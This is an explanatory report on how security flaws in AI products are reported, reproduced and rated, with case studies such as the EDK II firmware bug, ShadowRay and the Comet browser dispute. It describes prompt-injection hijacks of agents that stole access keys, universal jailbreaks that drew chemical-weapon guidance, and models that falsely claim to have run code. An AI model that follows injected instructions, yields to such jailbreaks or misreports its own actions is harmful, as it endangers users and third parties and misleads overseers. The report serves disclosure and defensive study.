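# Demonstrated exploitability and speculative threat in reports of AI vulnerabilities

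## How are security flaws reported, proved and rated?

For about thirty years, computer security has had a routine for handling reports of security flaws in products. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker checks the claim and repairs the product, and the details are then published with a catalogue number and a severity score. People now use the same routine for reports about AI systems, but the evidence in those reports varies widely. Some include a working attack on a product that millions of people use, while others rest on an untested suspicion that a model secretly works against its users. Telling them apart requires a few terms that security engineers use more strictly than most people do.

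A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its security rules forbid. CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that the US non-profit MITRE manages, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*). This means an attacker can read what should stay secret, alter what should not change, or stop the system working.

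Suppose the back door of a house has a latch that a plastic card can push open. The latch is the vulnerability, and sliding the card in to open it is the exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. A burglar who works that street is the threat. Risk combines the chance of a break-in with what the owner would lose, so it is much higher for a jeweller than for the owner of an empty shed with the same latch. If a locksmith opens the latch this way while the owner watches, that is a proof of concept. It demonstrates the flaw, but may not show that a full burglary would succeed if there is an alarm inside. Exploitability is how feasible the break-in is for a realistic burglar, given the access, effort and luck required, so a high garden wall lowers it even if the latch stays the same.

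### From discovery to publication

Most discoveries are unconfirmed at first. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone has checked whether it is real. Outside security firms then check the candidates, and validated findings go privately to the software's maintainers.

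In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. When many companies ship the same code, a coordinator such as CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, may notify all of them. In a firmware case that Sarvepalli (2026) wrote up for CERT/CC, a researcher at the security firm Eclypsium reported the problem, and CERT/CC notified the firmware supplier AMI and the network company Cisco on 8 April 2026. AMI confirmed the next day that it was affected. The record lists AMI as affected under one of the case's three CVE identifiers and as "unknown" under the other two.

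The vendor's first job is to reproduce the flaw by following the reporter's steps on the same version. If the vendor succeeds, the claim no longer depends on one person's word, and an organisation with authority over that product assigns a CVE identifier. MITRE settles disputes. According to Cattell and colleagues, a full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database should then include the affected products, the type of underlying weakness, and a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10 based on factors such as whether the attacker needs a password.

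Fixing a flaw is usually the slowest step. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight, had been patched. Publishing details of the unpatched flaws would show attackers what they could still exploit. Anthropic gave this reason for withholding most of its findings when it described the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview. At that time, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

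A vendor with no deadline can leave customers exposed for years, and someone less scrupulous may find the same flaw in the meantime, so finders usually keep a flaw secret for only 90 days after reporting it privately. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in other companies' products, did most to establish that figure in the 2010s. It is a convention, and CERT/CC's default is 45 days. Finders often agree to wait longer when many companies have to handle the repair. According to CERT/CC (2026), the firmware supplier Insyde planned to go public in the Eclypsium case on 8 July, which was 91 days after the notices to AMI and Cisco.

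### Four levels of evidence

A report can pass through all these steps and still leave open how far anyone has got with the attack. Four levels of evidence cover the range:

1. Argued only. Someone reasons from the code, the design or the circumstances that an attack should be possible, and nobody has tried it. An unsorted "candidate" belongs here unless it comes with a crash that someone can repeat.
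2. Shown in a laboratory. The attack worked under conditions that the tester arranged, such as a chosen software version on a private network.
3. Shown on a real product. The attack worked against the product as customers get it, with its ordinary settings and defences in place.
4. Seen in real attacks. Someone has used the flaw against a victim who had not agreed to a test.

A CVSS score estimates a flaw's severity from how bad the consequences would be and how hard the attack is, so a flaw can score near the maximum with no attack on record. In a statement to CERT/CC, Insyde gave its flaw a score of 8.2 and said it believed most of its customers were unaffected, because their devices leave out the component involved.

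Public vulnerability records list a flaw's severity separately from evidence that it can be or has been exploited. OpenCVE's *Un-verified kernel bypass Secure Boot mechanism in direct boot mode* (2025) describes a flaw that let unverified code past a start-up check. It lists a severity of 8.4 in one field and "Exploitation: none" in another. The second entry came from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which uses it to mean no known attacks and no public proof of concept. CISA recorded the entry eleven minutes after the flaw was published, according to GCVE's *Un-verified kernel bypass Secure Boot mechanism in direct boot mode* (2025), so it shows only that CISA knew of neither at that time.

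### The EDK II network-boot flaw

An ordinary software case from autumn 2026 shows how reporting, proof and rating fit together, and how badly a headline can confuse them. When someone turns on a computer, software called UEFI firmware starts the hardware and then loads the operating system. Most manufacturers base theirs on EDK II, an open-source project. CVE-2026-97631 is a flaw in the EDK II code for network booting, in which a machine loads its operating system from a server instead of its own disk. Data centres do this routinely to install or rebuild servers in bulk.

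Baran (2026), in *Critical UEFI Firmware Flaw Could Expose Millions of Servers*, describes two errors in how the firmware handles ICMP error messages, the small packets that network equipment sends to report a problem. During a network boot, the firmware copies each message it receives into a 504-byte space, and it keeps copying past the end if the message is longer. After copying each piece of a message, it also moves the writing position forward by the total length so far instead of the length of that piece. Three pieces of 300 bytes should start at positions 0, 300 and 600, but the last starts at 900. As a result, bytes that the attacker chose end up in memory that belongs to something else.

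An attacker can easily use this flaw to crash the machine and stop it from starting. Running their own code is harder, because they must know the exact firmware build to place a fake instruction where the firmware will pick it up. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), Google's firmware security team found the bug in May with a review system built on Gemini models, and wrote a proof of concept showing that an attacker could run code this way. The attack code repaired the damaged memory to prevent a crash, then switched off the firmware's signature checks. As a result, the machine loaded an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, which is meant to prevent this, was still on. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September from the source code alone, and also drafted a fix and tests for it.

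Google's result is strong evidence, but it comes from a laboratory, where the tester picks the firmware build and the moment of the boot. A real attacker would have to be able to send packets to the target, learn its address and its build, and strike while it was booting over the network. The attacker's code also runs only once, as the journalist Dan Goodin noted in a report reproduced in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), so a lasting break-in needs a further program that survives a restart. Machines that start from their own disk can't be attacked this way. However, MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) says that many servers try the network first every time they power on, so a patient attacker has more chances than the phrase "during a network boot" might suggest.

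TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10, a defensible score for an attack that needs no password and runs before the operating system's defences load. The score does not measure whether anyone has carried out the attack. On 28 October, Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, described an exploit as "in circulation" and "explicitly targeting servers and data centers", which most readers would take to mean that attacks were under way. As of 2 December, however, ThreatRoundup (2026), in *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug*, found no reported attacks and no entry in CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It found reports of exploit code in three public repositories but cautioned that fake proofs of concept that infect the people who download them are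 common. An automated forecast put the chance of exploitation in the following 30 days at 1.7%, higher than for 77.9% of catalogued vulnerabilities.

A defender would want to know that the flaw had a critical score, a convincing laboratory demonstration, some public code of uncertain quality and no known victim.

Google and Anthropic had agreed to keep the flaw secret until January 2027, Goodin reported, but in September AMI posted a description and a proposed fix on EDK II's public code site. Anyone who can read a patch can work out what it repairs, and TianoCore brought its advisory forward to 22 October. Baran noticed that the advisory page still had the words "Not patched currently" after the project had merged the fix.

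A merged fix does little to protect a server until its manufacturer builds new firmware and the owner installs it. HPE had repaired firmware available for several server lines by mid-November, while Supermicro offered it for many older boards only on request. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warned that the repair could take months to reach machines in use, and ThreatRoundup reports that the company estimates 6 to 12 months or more for critical firmware fixes in general. These delays are the argument for a long embargo. But two teams with different tools found the same 18-year-old bug within about four months of each other, and the project's maintainers now argue that secrecy achieves little when somebody else's AI can find the same flaw cheaply.

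### Where an AI flaw can lie

The EDK II flaw is a mistake in identifiable lines of code, and anyone with the right firmware build can trigger it again. Some flaws in AI products are of this kind, and the usual routine handles them well enough. They are in the software around the model: the website, the libraries that load and run the model, or the program that carries out the commands it writes. Cattell and colleagues point to CVE entries for common machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch, and to a 2023 entry in which an attack through a language model let an outsider run code on the host computer.

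A flaw can also lie in the model's behaviour, even when all the code around it works as written. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection is text placed in something the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. Older systems had behavioural flaws too. The security firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, and CERT issued a formal note about the flaw, but it received no CVE identifier.

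The remaining place for a flaw is in the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does) or in its training data. Someone who can tamper with either might plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. A reviewer can't find a backdoor by reading the weights like source code, because they contain no lines that spell out the behaviour.

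Flaws in behaviour, weights or training data complicate nearly every step of the routine, starting with reproduction. The same prompt can work on one attempt and fail on the next, and Cattell and colleagues observe that models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states. Users also expect some mistakes. In their example, telling the maker of a spam filter that one bad email got through is almost useless, but an easy method for getting any email through is a finding. Most consumer models also run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can change the version without users noticing, and after that an outsider can no longer repeat the test.

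Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Developers told them that a repair depends on knowing the model, its version and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Of these details, most forms asked only for the model's name. A single attack may also work on models from several companies, and the finder then has to work out whose rules cover it and report it to each company separately.

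Fixing a model can also be harder than fixing ordinary software. A programmer can correct a faulty length calculation in an afternoon. Changing how a model behaves may mean retraining it, which can change other behaviour too. It may instead mean adding a filter that blocks the known attack but perhaps not its variants. Sometimes the only practical repair is outside the model. When researchers showed that they could copy an email filter by studying the scores it gave out, the remedy was to give out less information. If the flaw is in an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer can publish a better version but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

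## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system, and who decides?

A flaw that an outsider finds in an AI product must first meet the vendor's own definition of a flaw. Companies that want such reports publish a disclosure policy, which lists the products people may test and the kinds of flaw the company accepts ("in scope") or refuses ("out of scope"). A report can be accurate and repeatable but still out of scope, in which case the company need not reply or fix the flaw. Some policies also include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who keep to the rules. The scope can therefore determine whether a test was permitted research or a breach of the terms of use.

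### What 264 vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. The researchers chose vendors from nine product lists from the market-research firm Gartner because many companies advertise AI that they barely use. They looked for each vendor's policy in the standard file where websites publish security contacts, on bug bounty platforms, and through web searches. They then checked the vendor's own site.

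They found no public way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and another 16% had a formal policy but paid nothing. The remaining 21 companies gave only an email address or a contact form.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers split the AI passages into 422 units and sorted them by theme. Two researchers separately sorted the same 100 units and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The companies that build the models were the most forthcoming. About half of them mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data-science and machine-learning platforms.

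The table gives the number of times that policies accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of flaw, by Piao and colleagues' count.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Acting without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Tampering with training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
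| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors readily accept a flaw as a vulnerability when the description names a security rule it breaks, such as the rule that one customer cannot read another's data. They are much less willing to accept complaints about what the model wrote. The pattern is fairly clear, though the numbers are small.

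Most vendors with a reporting channel have not said whether they accept AI reports, and only seven explicitly refused them. Vendors that say nothing may still fix AI flaws. Cursor's policy, for example, did not mention AI flaws, but the company patched one in its AI coding tool that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Piao and colleagues could read public policies but could not observe private bounty schemes or how vendors handled the reports they received. Their 18% is therefore the share of vendors that had told outsiders what to expect, and the share that would fix a serious AI flaw is probably higher.

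The policies have also been changing quickly. The earliest AI clause the researchers found dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. At least twenty companies changed their AI rules in 2024, and more than fifteen did so in the first eight months of 2025.

### Abuse that comes with the feature

The title of the study is a phrase from Google. The company routes reports of abuse to a separate programme because it considers abuse risks often inherent to product features. For example, a tool that writes persuasive letters for a charity will also write them for a fraudster, even though no line of its code is faulty. OpenAI gave a similar reason for excluding model behaviour from its bug bounty, writing that such issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

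Other vendors gave more practical reasons. Eight excluded reports that showed no real impact on security, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five objected that nobody could reproduce the result consistently. GitHub said it accepted some low risks to keep its product usable. Piao and colleagues offer a comparison in the vendors' favour, noting that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of an abusive message.

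This argument is strongest when the only harm is in the words themselves, and much weaker when a model's output makes something happen to another person. Customers whose records are stolen from a company are no better off because the attacker used prompt injection instead of a malformed database query. Some vendors already make this distinction, and one policy accepts certain AI flaws only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data.

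A dispute over the train company Eurostar's chatbot shows how this line can work against the person who reports a problem. In December 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners reported four security issues in the chatbot. A developer who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, replied on mldangelo.pages.dev that most of the report described expected behaviour, along with some possible improvements and one minor web bug. The developer generally counts something as a vulnerability only if someone has crossed a security boundary, such as a login or the separation between two customers, and has demonstrated an effect such as stolen data. Getting a chatbot to write a rude poem on the user's own screen meets neither condition.

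Vendors sometimes apply the phrase "expected behaviour" to flaws that do cross a boundary. An opinion piece from The Register, which ThreatCluster reposted in April 2026, gives the example of researchers who hijacked AI agents made by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The agents work inside GitHub, the code-hosting site, and the researchers used them to steal access keys. All three companies paid bounties. Anthropic paid $100 and raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4. The columnist complains that vendors in such cases may add a warning to their documentation without fixing the underlying problem. A bounty is good evidence that the vendor believed the finding, but it doesn't commit the vendor to fixing the flaw.

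It can also be unclear who is responsible for a flaw. An AI browser, for instance, combines a model, a browser and the websites the user visits. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) is an account by researchers who reported flaws in such browsers and in the stored memories of AI systems. They write that vendors almost always said the flaws were not their problem, because they took responsibility only for the security of the model itself. That left prompt injection, browser weaknesses and user error outside the vendors' programmes, so an attack that needs all three can be out of scope for every vendor.

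### Why jailbreaks have nowhere to go

Jailbreaks fit poorly with the traditional definition of a vulnerability, which is based on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The person who types the jailbreak also receives the answer, so no data leaks. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session, and adds that preventing them completely may be infeasible. But if the answer is a method for making a chemical weapon, the people at risk are outside the system, and the traditional definition doesn't cover harm to them.

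In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that this gap is dangerous. Both have relevant experience and a stake in the matter. Barton-Cooper has tried to report jailbreaks as an independent researcher, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. Their main concern is the universal jailbreak, which works consistently across many kinds of harmful request. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of these in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

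They write that, as of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or had no programme. SpaceXAI directed reports about model behaviour to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google pointed people to the feedback buttons in its products, which let a user mark a single response as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it.

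OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless it consents to publication. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether a participant who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another. The vendor also grades findings by criteria that researchers cannot see. Researchers outside the programmes face a legal risk, because trying to extract harmful answers breaks the usage rules and safe harbour may not cover a kind of flaw that the policy excludes.

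Vendors have a real argument for secrecy, because anyone who publishes a working jailbreak for weapons questions gives it to every user of the model before the company can respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they object to secrecy with no end date. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and to tell governments and other affected developers.

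The two sides also disagree about how hard these problems are to fix. Google says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims can be true, since a company may block one class in a week but keep facing new ones. But if a few examples are enough to block a class, Google has good reason to accept reports that supply them, even if a complete fix is difficult.

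Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that help with hacking is much more open than its weapons programme. It opened after the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, reportedly over such a jailbreak. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other vendors, and publish once the timing is agreed, although Anthropic pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why this programme is open and the weapons programme is closed. The timing supports their conclusion but does not rule out the simpler explanation that leaked weapons instructions stay dangerous for good, whereas many leaked software flaws lose their value once people install a patch.

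Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies may prefer not to acknowledge reports, because a written record of a known risk could help someone sue for negligence. They have no evidence that this incentive, which legal scholars have described, explains any particular unanswered email.

### FLARE-AI: one form for every kind of flaw

Another approach is to collect every kind of report in one place and sort them afterwards, rather than persuade each vendor to widen its scope. Longpre and colleagues took this approach with FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form released in mid-2026. They based it on their comparison of 12 existing systems and on interviews and trials with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC.

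They found five failures in the existing systems:

- Researchers often did not know where to report. Many had never heard of OpenAI's or Anthropic's channels.
- The scopes were hard to interpret and did not match. Google's programme, for example, defined four categories of prompt attack and accepted three.
- The forms asked for different details and often left out what an engineer would need to act.
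- Reports tended to stay with whoever received them. The researchers saw little evidence that developers passed them to competitors whose models might share the flaw.
- Few systems gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, where merely keeping the evidence can be a crime.

The 12 systems had smaller gaps too. Only three let people report anonymously, and only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, which recipients said they needed to know to decide what to handle first.

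The FLARE-AI form has eight steps and up to 30 fields, six of which are compulsory: an identifier for the reporter, the system affected, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Reporters can add a session identifier so that the developer can find the conversation in its logs. They can also give steps to reproduce the flaw, figures on how often it occurs, the groups affected, the policy it violates and any plans to publish, and can attach evidence files. If an attacker could use the flaw, the form has fields for the access they would need and their goal.

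FLARE-AI lets the reporter download the finished report without sending it to anyone, or choose developers, coordinators and public databases to receive it. It does not keep a copy by default. It suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers and writes the report in a format that other organisations' software can read, so the reporter does not have to fill out several different forms when a flaw affects several companies' models.

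It separates harm that has happened from harm that someone predicts by starting with two yes-or-no questions. These ask whether the flaw has already harmed people, rights, property or infrastructure, and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers sort reports into four types. If the flaw has caused harm, the report is a security incident when malicious use is involved and a real-world incident otherwise. If it has not, the report is a vulnerability when an attacker could use the flaw and a hazard when the danger comes from accident or ordinary use. A third question, about child sexual abuse material, stops the normal submission and directs the person to the proper authorities.

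This is an improvement on a form that has one box for "impact", where a reporter can write what happened and what might happen in the same sentence. But it doesn't separate demonstrated exploits from theoretical ones. Suppose one researcher has broken into a live product and another has only reasoned from a diagram that a break-in should be possible. If neither flaw has hurt anyone, both researchers answer "no" to past harm and "yes" to malicious use, and both file a vulnerability report. Steps to reproduce would distinguish the two reports, but the form makes them optional.

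Even the question about past harm can be hard to answer. Longpre and colleagues' sample report describes researchers who recovered part of the weights of two OpenAI models by sending them carefully chosen queries. The report marks this as both real-world harm and a real-world incident, although it also lists "testing" as how the flaw was found. On the four levels of evidence, this is an attack shown on a real product, with no sign of a hostile attacker. The leak of a trade secret is arguably a harm whoever causes it, but a database that counted such entries as incidents would still mix research results with cases that had actual victims.

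No one knows yet whether the form will improve matters. Its designers have tried it with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it changes how many reports arrive or how fast companies respond. No developer is required to act on the reports it receives.

### ShadowRay: a design choice that attackers used

CVE-2023-48022, which security researchers call ShadowRay, is a clear case of attackers exploiting behavior that the software's maker had declined to call a flaw. Ray is open-source software from Anyscale that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across a cluster of computers. Users submit work through an interface called the Jobs API, which runs whatever commands it receives. In the versions at issue, it did not check who sent them, so anyone who could reach the interface over a network could run code on the cluster.

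The security firm Bishop Fox discovered Ray's missing login in August 2023 and reported it to Anyscale, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. The CVE entry appeared on 28 November. Two days later, Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) responded to it and to four other recent entries for Ray. Anyscale described all five problems as "bugs rather than vulnerabilities" and said it had fixed all of them except the missing login. Plushcap, summarising the statement, reports that Anyscale considered the lack of a login inside the cluster a design decision because the security boundary lies outside it. Anyscale nevertheless planned to add a login later as an extra layer of defence.

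MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) is tagged "disputed" and includes Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray's documentation restricts its use to a strictly controlled network. It also includes a severity score of 9.8 from CISA. These two judgements are less contradictory than they look, because Anyscale was describing Ray on a network that keeps attackers out, while CISA scored what happens when an attacker can already reach it.

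Many Ray users had left their servers exposed to the internet. Wiz dates the first attacks to September 2023, before the CVE entry existed. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had compromised thousands of these servers. They used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and stole passwords and data from running AI systems. Actual attacks are the highest of the four levels of evidence, and this evidence arrived within months of Anyscale's statement. Yet CISA's assessment of 29 March 2024, which remained in the entry as of its December 2025 update, lists only a proof of concept, so a reader who relied on that field alone would have missed the attacks.

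*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign of attacks on Ray servers, which Oligo spotted in early November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers sent servers across the internet a job that only contacted a web address they controlled. If a server made contact, the attackers knew it would run jobs from strangers. They then submitted jobs that installed mining software and used Ray's scheduler to run it on every machine in the cluster. To avoid attention, they used only about 60% of the processing power and disguised their programs as ordinary system processes.

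Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its earlier research. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or already compromised, and some of the exposed servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Oligo also sells protection against such attacks, but its evidence for them is direct, because it could read the attackers' code and the history of their jobs on hijacked clusters. The two researchers concede part of Anyscale's case, writing that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed".

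Anyscale eventually added a login, an access token that customers can turn on from version 2.52.0. The security company VulnCheck then assigned a separate identifier, CVE-2025-34351, to the token being off by default. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), VulnCheck rejected that identifier at MITRE's request because, under the catalogue's dispute policy, the report "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". The new identifier also conflicted with the existing entry. The original entry stayed, and OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a copy in another public database, still marked it as disputed in August 2026. The catalogue has therefore deferred to the vendor's account of its design in one case and kept a disputed entry in the other, although both concern a missing login on the same software.

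### SquareX and Perplexity

A dispute over Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, began in the same month as Oligo's second report but was based on much less evidence. SquareX, which sells browser security, announced in November 2025 that Comet had a little-documented interface that let its built-in extensions run commands on the user's computer. Browsers normally isolate extensions from the rest of the computer to limit the damage a malicious one can do.

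To demonstrate the danger, SquareX installed a malicious extension that impersonated one of Comet's own. The fake extension inserted a script into Perplexity's website. The script called Comet's built-in assistant extension, which used the interface to launch ransomware on the test computer. SquareX argued that an attacker could reach the interface without a fake extension by finding a flaw in Perplexity's website or breaking into the company. It demonstrated neither route and described no attack on a real user.

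Perplexity called the research fake. It said a person would have to turn on the browser's developer mode and install the malware by hand, and that Comet asks for consent before it sets up a connection to local programs. The companies also disagreed about whether SquareX had given Perplexity a usable report before publishing. SquareX later said Perplexity had released an update that disabled the interface and stopped the demonstration from working.

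Perplexity's objection has some merit. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a complaint from a software developer, describes a recurring kind of report that assumes an earlier break-in and then presents normal behaviour as the flaw. Malware that a victim installs by hand is a problem in any browser, so the useful comparison is between what a malicious extension could do in Comet and what it could do elsewhere. If SquareX was right about the interface, the extension gained control of the whole computer, which most browsers would have prevented.

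SquareX had therefore shown, under conditions it arranged, that the interface could make a bad extension much more dangerous. The claim that attackers could take over Comet users' computers through Perplexity's website was argued but not tested. The update doesn't show which company was right, since a vendor may disable a risky feature without agreeing that it was a vulnerability, or to end a public quarrel. It does suggest that Perplexity could do without the interface, at least for a time.

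### What "intended behaviour" settles

When a vendor calls something intended behaviour, customers learn that they should not wait for a patch. This was the most useful fact in the dispute over the original Ray flaw, because no upgrade would close the interface by itself, so the people running Ray had to block outside access. Customers also learn where the vendor thinks its responsibility ends. Calling something intended behaviour can be a complete answer to a report that shows a product doing what its documentation describes, with nobody else affected.

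What a flaw is called doesn't settle whether it can be exploited, because every such defence depends on a condition that the vendor does not control. Anyscale relied on customers keeping Ray on a private network, which was a reasonable instruction, but a scan of the internet showed that a great many people had not followed it. Perplexity argued that almost nobody would turn on developer mode and install a malicious extension. That is plausible, but neither company published figures on how many users do. Google excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that the effects stay within one user's session, but that reasoning fails whenever the user acts on a dangerous answer outside the session. Someone judging a disputed report can leave the vendor and the catalogue to name the flaw, and check whether the condition holds where people use the product.

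## What must a demonstration show when a model's behaviour varies?

Testing an attack on an AI product is harder than testing one on an open server like Ray, because the same test can give different results. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and the software that runs it usually picks each piece partly at random from the likely options. An email with hidden instructions may hijack an assistant once and do nothing the next time. A single success proves that the attack is possible, but the engineer fixing it and the customer deciding how much to worry also need to know how often it works and under what conditions.

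### What to record

Suppose a researcher claims that text hidden in an email makes an office assistant forward the user's invoices to a stranger. A sound report would include:

- The exact model version and the date of the test, since one product name can cover many versions in a year.
- The settings, such as how much randomness the software allows and which safety filters were on.
- The full input, which means the whole email, the user's request, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions. If the user had told the assistant to obey every email, the result would mean much less.
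- The tools and permissions. An assistant that can send mail by itself is more dangerous than one that waits for the user to click "approve".
- The number of attempts, including the failures.
- The number of successes, under a rule that the researcher fixed beforehand. A draft that the assistant never sent should not count as a forwarded invoice.
- The security effect, which here would be a test invoice arriving in an outside mailbox.

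Researchers often leave out failed attempts, which can badly distort a result. If a researcher tries 200 wordings of an attack once each, and each has a 1% chance of working, about two can be expected to succeed. The researcher may conclude that those two wordings are especially powerful when they were only lucky. Researchers can check this by rerunning the successful wordings many times in fresh sessions.

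Vendors already ask for much of this information. Microsoft asks for the product version, any special configuration, steps to reproduce the flaw on a fresh installation, proof-of-concept code, and an explanation of how an attacker could use the flaw. For its Copilot assistant, it also asks for the conversation ID, which should let its engineers look up the exchange instead of relying on the reporter's copy.

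### Screenshots and a model's own account

A screenshot contains very little of this. Anyone can edit a web page in their own browser before taking the picture. Even an unedited screenshot usually leaves out the earlier messages, the settings and the failures. It also shows only what the model wrote, so if a chatbot prints a customer's address, readers can't tell from the picture whether the address came from a database or the model made it up.

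A model's description of its own actions is weak evidence that it took them. A chatbot asked to run code may write convincing output without running anything. Microsoft lists reports of this behaviour among those that typically earn no bounty, describing it as a hallucination in which the "model pretends to run arbitrary code".

Testers should check a model's claims about what it has done by looking for an effect outside the conversation. A tester can give the model harmless code that contacts a web server the tester controls, then check the server's log for a visit. The ShadowRay attackers used the same method to learn which machines would run their jobs. A model's claim that it sabotaged someone's work also needs outside evidence, from changed files or a log of the commands it ran.

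### How many tries are enough?

Let p be the probability that an attack works on one try. Each try then fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, so that one result does not affect the next, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The attack therefore works at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.99^100). The table applies the formula to other rates.

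| Success rate per try | Chance of at least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% (one in 100,000) | 0.01% | 0.1% | about 300,000 |

How much a low success rate protects people depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Someone who types jailbreaks into their own account can repeat them many times with little effort, but someone who wants to hijack one particular executive's assistant may get a single try before the executive notices a strange email. If the attacker instead sends that email to 10,000 people with the same assistant, a 1% success rate means about 100 victims.

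The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false in practice. If a filter always catches a certain phrase, repeating a blocked attempt that contains it won't help. A vendor may also suspend an account after ten suspicious requests, before the attacker can make a hundred.

If an attack fails in all n tries, its true success rate could still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the highest rate that would still produce n failures at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% upper bound is about 3% after a hundred failed tries and about 0.3% after a thousand. The true rate may be much lower, or zero.

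Very rare behaviour therefore takes many tries to rule out. If something happens once in 100,000 tries, a tester needs about 300,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who stops at 1,000 has about a 1% chance. Yet a product that handled ten million requests a day would show the behaviour about 100 times daily. A user and a developer can therefore both be honest when the user reports something strange and the developer can't reproduce it. This is one reason why replays of a single odd session, like those in the dispute over a Qwen model in October 2026, are hard to interpret.

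The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If every trial used English, 300,000 clean results would reveal little about what the model does in Finnish, and more English trials wouldn't help.

### What the bounty programmes require

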